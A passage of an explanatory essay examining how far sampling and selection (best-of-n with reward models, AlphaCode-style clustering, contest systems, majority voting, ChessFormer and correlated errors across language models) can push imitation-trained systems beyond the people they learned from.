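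Commenters on the post raised two objections. The first was that it makes little sense to compare how hard it is to predict text with how hard it is to be human, because the brain also predicts what its senses will report and nobody does that perfectly either. Yudkowsky agreed that such a comparison would be false and said he hadn't intended it. The second was that rewarding superhuman prediction doesn't mean any real model will achieve it. The commenter saw no reason to think existing designs could get that good with a realistic size and amount of training text. This objection is more serious, and the post doesn't answer it, because the post only rebuts an argument that a ceiling must exist and doesn't show how far above human ability a real predictor would get.

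Yudkowsky's own analogy illustrates a further difficulty for a selection-only system. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict his mistakes will make those mistakes when she plays him, though she isn't prone to them herself. Similarly, a perfect predictor of engineers writes plans with engineers' errors in them. Its extra ability doesn't show in its samples when the prompt asks for ordinary human work.

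The ability might show when the prompt calls for text that records something other than an author's judgement. Suppose utilities publish reports that describe a repair scheme and then give the measured leakage a year later. To continue such a report for an untried scheme, a very good predictor would have to write a good forecast of the result. The chief engineer could then rank her 100 plans by their forecast savings, and the proposer would be helping with selection too. Whether today's models could forecast well enough to be useful has to be tested and can't be settled by the arguments in the post.

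Another commenter repeated the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model's samples get worse as they get longer. The model learned to continue text written by people, but it generates text by continuing its own. If it writes "the queen was captured" in a chess commentary when the queen is still on the board, it continues as if that were true and drifts further from anything a person would write. Others replied that a model can reread and correct its work, as a person does, though the commenter had found ChatGPT bad at this. If the drift is real, long outputs have a lower p, and selection among whole attempts works less well. Stepwise selection would be less affected, because a competent selector would discard the false statement before the model built on it.

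### When the selector makes mistakes

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes a perfect selector, and real selectors make mistakes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when those mistakes make additional samples harmful. It considers problems with a definite right answer, where a reward model scores every candidate and best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.

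With few samples, picking the top-scoring answer usually works if right answers score higher on average. With many samples, the most extreme scores come from the group whose scores vary more. So if wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, the top score will eventually belong to a wrong answer. In that case, accuracy rises at first as the number of samples grows, then falls toward zero.

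When both sets of scores are normally distributed, the top score among n answers is roughly the group's mean plus √(2 log n) of its standard deviations. Let d be the amount by which right answers outscore wrong ones on average, and let g be the amount by which the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores exceeds that of the right answers' scores. The two top scores are equal when d = g√(2 log n), and solving for n gives the turnover point:

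n* = exp(d² / 2g²)

Suppose right answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 2, g is 0.5, and n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. With that many samples, the best right answer and the best wrong answer both score about 6. With more, the best wrong answer scores higher. The formula only approximates the number of samples at which accuracy peaks, but it agreed well with the peak in the paper's simulations.

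Even when the right answers' scores vary as much as the wrong answers' scores or more, an imperfect selector improves slowly with more samples. With a perfect selector, doubling the samples squares the chance of failure, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect selector, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of the number of samples, so doubling the samples only divides it by a fixed number.

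They tested the theory on 10,000 sampled answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics and programming, and scored the answers with six reward models. In 71 per cent of cases the right answers scored higher on average but the wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for an eventual decline in accuracy. On the problems where extra samples did harm, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose a right answer 19 per cent of the time with 32 samples and less than 6 per cent with 8,192.

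Over all the problems, though, the same reward model's accuracy rose from 31.5 to 34.3 per cent as the number of samples grew from 32 to 8,192. The formula suggests an earlier fall, after only about 20 samples based on this reward model's average scores and spreads on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The mismatch probably arises because the formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while the wrong answers' scores are lopsided. Much of their extra spread comes from very low scores, which never win. So the danger of a fall is real, but a large variance alone doesn't show that it will come after few samples.

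As a remedy, the researchers also propose estimating the turnover point from the scores as they come in and stopping sampling there. On the harmed problems, this reduced the Allen Institute model's decline, leaving accuracy at 11.6 per cent with a budget of 8,192 samples. It used about a third fewer samples overall but made little difference to accuracy across all problems. The researchers' theory doesn't cover open-ended tasks like writing a leak-reduction plan.

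A more general result gives the sceptics a stronger argument. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse beyond a critical number of samples, and that every method of choosing among samples has a limit. They measure the selector's error by averaging it over the proposer's ordinary outputs. An output that the proposer writes once in 10,000 times hardly affects this average, so a selector can have a tiny average error and still be completely wrong about the rare outputs that a developer draws thousands of samples to find.

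In the worst case, the best achievable result falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of √(C × e). Here e is the selector's mean squared error and C, for a single best answer, is one divided by the proposer's chance of writing it. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the selector's typical error is 0.01, so e is 0.0001. If the proposer writes the best answer once in 100 attempts, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.025. If it writes the best answer once in 10,000 attempts, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Drawing more samples can't remove this shortfall. The paper's algorithm stops favoring higher scores above a threshold that the developer sets. It doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows, but it is subject to the same limit.

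With a better selector, accuracy can keep rising as samples are added. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes selectors trained with reinforcement learning to give verdicts that match the known answers. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy with the selector built on Qwen3-4B rose from 73.8 to 79.0 per cent as the number of samples grew from 32 to 128, but with the one built on Llama3-8B it stayed between 59 and 61 per cent. Accuracy rose with both selectors on a set from the AIME, a harder competition, but that set has only 30 problems, so each change in score amounts to one or two problems.

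Stepwise selection avoids the turnover, because 10 candidates per step is far below the 3,000 in the worked example, but the selector still makes ordinary mistakes. With the scores from that example and half the candidates right, it would choose a right step from 10 candidates about 88 per cent of the time. Over 100 steps, the task would succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, which is far better than once in 10³⁰ but still useless to the chief engineer. To reach the calculated 91 per cent, the selector has to be almost perfect at every step.

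## Large-scale sampling in programming contests

Developers have used selection on a larger scale in programming contests than in any other field, sampling up to a million candidate programs for a single problem. In a typical contest, entrants have about three hours to write programs for five to ten problems. Each problem has a description and one or two example tests, which pair an input with its correct output. When an entrant submits a program, a server runs it on a larger set of hidden tests, and in most contests the program earns credit only if it passes them all within the time limit.

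Contests let researchers measure the reach limit and the recognition limit separately. If a system may submit every program it has written, the hidden tests select almost perfectly, and the score depends only on what the proposer can reach. Limiting the system to ten submissions makes it guess which of its programs are right, and the drop in score measures the loss from poor selection. The rankings also show whether a system beat the typical entrant or the best one.

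AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 learned to solve contest problems from programs that people wrote, so their results are direct evidence about human-like proposals. The proposers in the later systems had already gone through reinforcement learning, so those results show what selection adds to a proposer that does more than imitate people.

### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind built around a language model with up to 41 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model first on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then on 13,328 contest problems and the correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted for them. They labeled each program accordingly, and always gave the model the "correct" label when it wrote new programs.

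For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make the programs more varied, the researchers attached a random difficulty rating and random topic tags to each request. On one problem about prime numbers, 2,048 samples with the tag "number theory" included 29 correct programs, compared with 9 with the tag "brute force".

The system then ran every program on the example tests from the problem description, which eliminated about 99 per cent of them. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. On many others thousands passed, but the researchers allowed the system to submit only ten.

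To choose among the surviving programs, the system used a second model to write new test inputs for the problem. Nobody knew the correct outputs, but the system only needed to group programs that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

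It is less obvious that the proposer was an imitator because Li and colleagues trained it partly with GOLD, which they call an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary training pushes a model to cover every solution in its data. GOLD gives more weight to words to which the model already assigns high probability, so the model concentrates on the kinds of solution it can write well. But all the examples still come from people, and GOLD never rewards the model for its own programs. GOLD also made little difference, raising the share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter version from 23.2 to 24.2 per cent with a million samples.

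### AlphaCode against human programmers

With a million samples and ten submissions per problem, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 34.2 per cent of 117 problems that appeared after its training data ended. On a separate set of 165 newer problems, it solved 29.6 per cent with 100,000 samples. Both figures are probably too high, because the tests in these sets often accept programs that are too slow. When the researchers inspected accepted programs for 50 problems, 4 per cent gave wrong answers and another 42 per cent were too slow.

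The comparison with people avoids this weakness because the researchers submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces, a website that hosts contests and runs its own full tests. They simulated ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 entrants. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 per cent, just below the median entrant. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72 per cent of users who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues think the rating looks better than the rankings because stronger programmers enter more contests.

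AlphaCode was therefore about as good as a typical entrant, but far from the best. A typical entrant is better than most people who can program, since few of them enter contests. On the newer set of problems, AlphaCode solved 69.5 per cent of those rated 800 to 1100, the easiest band, and 7.8 per cent of those rated 2400 to 2700. The simulation also assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips ran throughout each contest.

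The solutions were not copied from the training data. The researchers tried one stored solution from every training problem on the 117 problems, and none solved any of them. They also examined 50 of AlphaCode's programs and found that the passages shared with the training data were mostly routine code for reading input. This supports Byrnes's concession that a system can do a good deal of new work by recombining familiar parts.

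### What more samples bought

Li and colleagues measured how the share of problems solved rose with the number of samples, keeping the number of submissions fixed at ten. The plain imitator here is a model trained only to predict the next piece of human-written code, without GOLD or the correctness labels.

| Proposer and selector | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
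| Plain imitator, 1 billion parameters, example tests only | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Full training, 1 billion parameters, with clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Full training, 41 billion parameters, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Even the plain imitator's success rate rose by about four percentage points with every tenfold increase in samples, and it nearly tripled between 1,000 samples and a million. This is good evidence that selection takes an imitator well beyond its ordinary output.

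Further gains require rapidly increasing numbers of samples. On any one problem, the sampling formula implies that success goes from unlikely to almost certain as the number of samples grows about thirtyfold. The overall solve rate rises much more slowly because problems differ enormously in how often the model solves them, so each tenfold increase in samples solves only a few more. If the largest model kept gaining 4.4 percentage points per tenfold increase, its average over this range, it would need about 10²¹ programs per problem to solve them all, and its gains were already shrinking at a million.

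Stating a problem more clearly can also make the proposer better at it, without any more samples. Li and colleagues took a contest problem that described a simple task through a story and replaced the story with one sentence saying what to compute. The share of correct samples rose from 12 to 55 per cent. An overseer who can restate a problem clearly may therefore help a selection-only system more than extra samples would.

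The recognition limit appears even with such good tests. When Li and colleagues submitted ten programs at random without filtering, extra samples made no difference. Filtering with the example tests and clustering made extra samples useful, but the system still did much worse than a perfect selector would have, and its results with ten submissions began to flatten at large sample sizes. The gap mattered less in real contests, because wrong submissions carry a penalty. In the two runs where the researchers also let AlphaCode submit more than ten programs, its average rank improved only from about the top 51 per cent to the top 49 per cent.

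These results don't show how far selection could take an accurate imitation of a human programmer, because AlphaCode was a poor one. Fewer than one in a hundred of its programs passed even the example tests, while about half of the human submissions that the researchers kept for their newer problems were correct. The comparison is unequal, since people usually run and fix a program several times before submitting it, so human submissions have already gone through some selection. Still, AlphaCode used most of its million samples to make up for errors that a competent person wouldn't make.

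### AlphaCode 2

A model that imitated human programmers better also performed better. The proposer in Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) began as Gemini Pro, one of the company's general language models. The researchers trained it, again with GOLD, on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and then briefly on higher-quality data. They made several versions of the model so that the samples would vary more.

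The system again wrote up to a million programs per problem. The example tests removed about 95 per cent, leaving 50,000 on average. It kept the ten largest clusters, and another copy of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, chose the best program from each.

On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43 per cent, against 25 per cent for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimates that it did better than 85 per cent of entrants on average, and better than 99.5 per cent in its two best contests. It needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode had done with a million. The gain came from improving the proposer and the scoring model, and no realistic increase in AlphaCode's sampling budget would have matched it.

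AlphaCode 2 was clearly better than the typical entrant, but unlike the proposer in the idealized profession of 10,000 engineers, it fell short of the best even with a million attempts. Its samples were weaker than the human programs it learned from, and nobody could tell it which of 50,000 plausible programs was right. Its developers wrote that much remained to be done before a system could reliably match the best human programmers, and that AlphaCode 2 needed too much trial and error to run at scale.

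In one experiment, the developers had human programmers specify extra properties that a correct program should have, and the system rose above the 90th percentile. The programmers helped the system recognize correct programs without writing the winning program themselves.

AlphaCode 2 is slightly less clear evidence about imitation because Google DeepMind doesn't state whether the Gemini Pro model had any reinforcement learning before this training, or who wrote the programs in the higher-quality dataset. Any training beyond imitating people would make AlphaCode 2 stronger than a pure imitator, so the finding that it fell short of the best people would still hold.

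### OpenAI's comparison of selection and training

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes systems whose proposers had already learned from their own successes and failures. One of them, o1-ioi, was built from o1, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it further on programming, again with reinforcement learning, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world programming championship for school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth 100 points split among separately scored subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

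The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It chose which to submit much as AlphaCode did, by clustering them by their outputs on new test inputs and ranking them with a learned scoring model and the public tests. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that submitting fifty of the same programs at random would have scored 156 on average, and that allowing 10,000 submissions per problem would have raised the score to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

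OpenAI's selector raised the score from 156 with random choice to 213. A perfect selector would have reached 362, so OpenAI's captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The larger gap, between 213 and 362, is the recognition limit, since the system had generated better programs but failed to submit them. The remaining 238 points, up to the maximum of 600, required programs that the proposer hadn't produced in 10,000 attempts, so a better selector couldn't have recovered any of them from those samples.

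On Codeforces, o1-ioi had an estimated rating of 1807 without selection, better than 93 per cent of competitors. Simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

OpenAI's next model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used a much simpler selector. It wrote 1,024 programs for each IOI problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. It scored 395.64, more than o1-ioi would have earned with a perfect selector and 10,000 submissions. On Codeforces, an earlier version of o3 reached a rating of 2724, better than 99.8 per cent of competitors, without any of the selection methods OpenAI designed for o1-ioi.

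This comparison suggests that further training raised the reach limit by more than selection could. It doesn't show how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, because o3 also had newer training data and OpenAI tested it on the 2024 problems after the contest. Neither side of the comparison used a human-like proposer.

Selecting and proposing also became harder to separate with o3, because it did some of the selecting itself before it handed over a candidate. For problems whose answers are hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, ran it and its solution on small inputs, and compared the results. o3 learned this procedure in training; OpenAI hadn't designed it.

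### A better selector for an open model

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) showed how much depends on the selector. The proposer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. For the 2025 IOI, the model wrote 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all.

The system clustered the programs by their outputs on 100 test inputs and then held a tournament between the clusters, with one program representing each. The same language model compared pairs of these programs and judged which was more likely to be right. Each representative played ten matches, and the system submitted up to 50 programs per problem from the clusters that won most often. It scored 446.75 points, enough for a gold medal and 26th place. The best human scored 591.23.

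The system scored 332 with 50 samples per subtask, and its score rose steadily as the number of samples increased to 5,000. The extra samples helped only because the tournament selected among them. When Samadi and colleagues instead chose 50 programs at random from the full set, the score was 300. Submitting programs from the largest clusters first, which is close to AlphaCode's rule, also scored 300, probably because correct programs for such hard problems are too rare to form a large cluster. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.

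The tournament therefore scored almost 150 points more than random choice would have from the same samples. Samadi and colleagues found that the gap between the actual score and the score with unlimited submissions widened as the number of samples grew, but in 35 of the 39 subtasks the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters. Up to 5,000 samples, the score showed no sign of the fall that Yano and colleagues' theory allows.

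Writing the programs and judging them in the tournament each took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers warn that the judging model may favour a program for its style or length. In a contest, the hidden tests expose such a mistake at once, but a chief engineer who used the same kind of judge to choose between leak-reduction plans might not discover it for years.

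Smaller models have since reached the same level. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time and was trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Another group at NVIDIA later measured about 223 points for a single attempt by this model, so roughly half of its gold-medal score came from making many attempts.

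### Systems that beat the best humans

Since late 2025, AI systems have solved contest problems that no human entrant solved. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a problem that no team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems.

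In July 2026, OpenAI entered a system in the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where 12 of the world's best programmers competed. The system won both divisions, one for open-ended optimization and one for exact algorithms, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division, it solved all five problems, including two that no finalist solved. It earned 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

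Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told the audience that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that let it use more computation during the contest. One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts. His description doesn't show how much of the victory came from selection and how much from the model.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, give a much fuller account of a win at the 2026 IOI. Their NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best of nearly 400 human contestants scored 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The researchers ran the system during the contest under the same time and submission limits, without internet access, but the organizers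 didn't supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

The NVIDIA system did more than select among proposals. In each of five rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from each other. It then put the scores and some of the earlier programs into the prompt for the next round, so later attempts could build on earlier ones.

On the 2025 problems, a general version of the larger NVIDIA model scored 304 with one attempt per problem and 505 with 200 attempts and no limit on submissions. The full procedure scored 502 with only 50 submissions, so feedback between rounds recovered nearly all the points the system would otherwise have lost by choosing the wrong programs to submit.

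Ficek and colleagues also trained a smaller model, which improved mostly through imitation. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning added only 11 more points. But the solutions came from another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both NVIDIA models still scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash on single attempts at the IOI. Both finished above it on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems, but the larger model had already been ahead there before this training.

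The larger model was also trained with reinforcement learning before it imitated DeepSeek's solutions. Its win over the best human contestant therefore shows that imitation and large-scale sampling can exceed human performance when the examples come from a strong AI. Among systems whose contest training used human programs, AlphaCode 2 still has the best result, at the 85th percentile.

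## Voting and averaging: chess models and crowds

The programming systems could run example tests before choosing what to submit. Many questions have no tests and no expert to judge the answers, but a system can still choose the most common answer. If 60 of 100 drafts say that a utility should replace its cast-iron pipes first, the system would return that answer. AlphaCode did something similar when it submitted programs from its largest clusters. Such a vote can beat the best individual voter, but only if the voters don't make the same mistakes.

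### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 65 per cent of the time, among 11 about 75 per cent, and among 101 about 98 per cent. On average 61 of the 101 voters choose correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls at least about two standard deviations below average. Voting makes a crowd less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 2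 per cent of the time.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. A chess position may have 30 legal moves. If 30 per cent of players would choose the best one and no other move gets more than 20 per cent, a large enough crowd will nearly always pick the best move, even though most of its members would have played something else.

Averaging does the same for quantities. At a fair in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* reports a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, and attributes the individual errors entirely to random noise. Stafford points out in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that the average can beat even the best individual in such cases, but that any bias the whole crowd shares remains.

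Averaging helps much less when people's errors are even slightly correlated. Suppose the errors in individual guesses have a standard deviation of 70 pounds. If the errors are independent, the average of 787 guesses would typically miss by 2.5 pounds. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, the average would typically miss by about 22 pounds, and adding more guessers would not reduce that.

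Shared errors limit votes in the same way. Suppose each of 101 voters is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent of the time on three quarters of the questions and only 15 per cent of the time on the rest, because of a common misconception. The majority is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a million voters would do no better. If the voters' errors were independent, a majority of the 101 would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

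### Why imitating a crowd is not enough

A model trained on many people's work has learned something like the distribution of their votes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when such a model can outperform all the people it imitates. They define "transcendence" as achieving a higher average reward on some task than the best expert in the training data.

Their first proof shows that plain imitation can't do this. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the data in every situation. A perfect imitator then behaves like an expert picked at random each time, and its average reward is the average of theirs:

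R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

An average is never higher than the largest number in it. If three players would score 50, 60 and 70 points, a model that imitates all three equally would score 60. The proof assumes the model has unlimited data and a perfect fit, so better training wouldn't help.

Changing a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely outputs, can help. The system usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 46, 36 and 18 per cent, and at 0.1 they become 79 per cent, 21 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Near zero the model almost always plays the first move, while temperatures above 1 bring the three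 probabilities closer together.

If the model has learned the mixture correctly, the probability it gives a move is the share of experts who would play it. Sampling at a temperature near zero therefore picks the move that would win a vote among them, without anyone having to judge the moves.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most popular output does. The proof does not show when this happens, so they work out two cases.

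In the first case, a single expert plays a perfect move some of the time and a random one otherwise. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and she moves at random 90 per cent of the time. She then plays the best move 13 per cent of the time and each of the others 3 per cent, so a model of her at low temperature plays perfectly. In the second case, there are several experts, each perfect in one kind of position and random elsewhere. With five of them, a model of the group gives the best move about 23 per cent of the probability in every position and each other move about 3 per cent. At low temperature it also plays perfectly, which no single expert does.

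In both cases the errors are random by assumption, so they never concentrate on one bad move. But real players often fall for the same trap, which makes a bad move popular.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games between real players on Lichess, a free chess website. They started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and removed those by players rated above a cutoff. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from players rated up to 1000, while ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 had higher cutoffs. The training data gave each game's moves and result as plain text, without the players' ratings, a board or the rules.

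Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced strength levels. The researchers had calibrated those levels on Lichess against bots that imitate human players of known strength. If a model couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93 out of 100, and a player rated 200 points above is expected to score about 76. So ChessFormer 1000 was much stronger than anyone it had learned from, and ChessFormer 1300 was clearly stronger. ChessFormer 1500 didn't surpass its best training players at any temperature.

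Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by replaying 100 of ChessFormer 1000's low-temperature games. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature moves raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The difference was small in many positions and more than five points in some, as one would expect if voting mainly removes blunders at important moments. The low-temperature moves also matched Stockfish's first choice 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

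The researchers attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To test this, they took positions that had occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread across the legal moves. Choices varied most in the data for ChessFormer 1000 and least in the data for ChessFormer 1500.

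That evidence is weak because positions after about move 16 are mostly unique, so the measure covers openings and endgames but misses much of the middle of the game. It also doesn't show whether players share errors, which is what matters for a vote, since players could make many different moves and still favour the same blunder.

The same results have another possible explanation. None of the three models got clearly beyond 1500, and that may be about as well as a small network can play from text without a board, whoever it learns from. Results from these three models aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the researchers'.

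The vote in the experiment is also less direct than the one in the theory, because the model writes a move one character at a time. Near zero temperature it writes the most popular next character, which need not begin the most popular move. If 30 per cent of players would make one particular pawn move and the other 70 per cent would split among several less popular knight moves, the model writes "N" for knight and so does not play the pawn move. A vote among complete moves might have done better or worse.

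### How good 1500 is

Lichess gives every new player a rating of 1500, so ChessFormer's best result matches the strength of an ordinary club or online player. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) lists much stronger models that also play without searching ahead, including a transformer with a Lichess blitz rating of 2895. A player rated 1500 would expect to score about one point in 3,000 games against it. That transformer learned from move evaluations by Stockfish, which plays much better than any human.

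Badanin's own model is a partial test of imitating stronger players. It has 210 million parameters, learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800, and always plays the legal move to which it assigns the highest probability. It reached a rating of 1837 against a limited Stockfish, and 1890 after further training on games by players rated 2200 or more. Badanin warns that these ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, not Lichess's, so they don't show whether the model outplays the players it learned from. But it chooses the most likely move of strong players and still plays far below the best engines, which supports the idea that voting helps less as the voters improve.

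Critics of the chess result mostly accept the numbers but dispute what the result is called. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* compares the model to Galton's crowd, since both do better by making less noisy predictions, and treats the experiment as evidence against artificial general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. They report that lower temperatures helped language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, but in that experiment they compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training data.

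The result is still encouraging for a selection-only system. Voting needs no expert selector, reward or search, and it can turn a proposer that imitates mediocre players into a system that outplays all of them. The gain is largest where people know what to do but often fail to do it.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Black played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft, the host, worried that the game would turn into a farce, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of online voters in 1996, so it recruited four players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves and set up a forum for discussion.

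The vote did remove individual mistakes. On move 46, nine per cent of voters wanted to promote a pawn at once, and on the next move 15 per cent wanted to retreat a knight. Either move would have lost the game for someone playing alone.

The World's best moves, however, came from analysis and persuasion. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it won 53 per cent of the vote after she and another analyst recommended it. She then kept a shared record of the variations forum members had examined, and stronger players began sending her ideas. On move 18 the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman found a subtle pawn move. Krush recommended it, and it beat the unanimous choice of the other three analysts by 43 per cent to 35. The voters followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

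This meant the voters were far from independent. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but endgame databases built later show that the World could still have drawn until move 54. On that move, Krush and other forum members recommended a pawn sacrifice that lost by force. Another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have drawn, but the voters followed Krush again.

One game isn't enough to establish how strong crowds are, and the World also had chess computers and a day or more for each move. Still, Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game, while Karpov's opponents, who had much less help, lost easily. This suggests that the crowd gained more from members building on one another's analysis than from counting their votes. Samples in a single round of selection can't build on one another, because each is generated without access to the others.

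### Crowds of language models

A developer could also combine the answers of several language models, hoping that different companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71. When two models both got a question wrong in the set answered by 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, their answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other set, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

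Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes voting less useful, because the most accurate models add the least to one another.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that the test marks as an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible cause, along with misconceptions and biases that models share from their training. It compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. The models were confident in the wrong answers they shared. With so few questions, some of the matches could be due to chance.

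In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access and took a majority vote. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time. That beat 11 of the 15 models and the overall average of about 75 per cent, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent alone. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 voters with the same average accuracy as these models would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

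At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the crowd has the answers but voting can't extract them. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The researchers tested only a vote in which every model counted equally. Giving more weight to the strongest four might help, but identifying them would first require graded questions.

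Many samples from one model make an even less diverse crowd than 15 models. Voting removes most slips in individual samples, such as a dropped minus sign, but it can't remove a misconception that appears in every sample.

Shared errors also weaken a selector that is itself a language model. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This bias was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A utility that used one model both to write its leak-reduction plans and to choose among them would risk overrating bad plans on every question the model misunderstands.

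### Knowledge that is spread among the members

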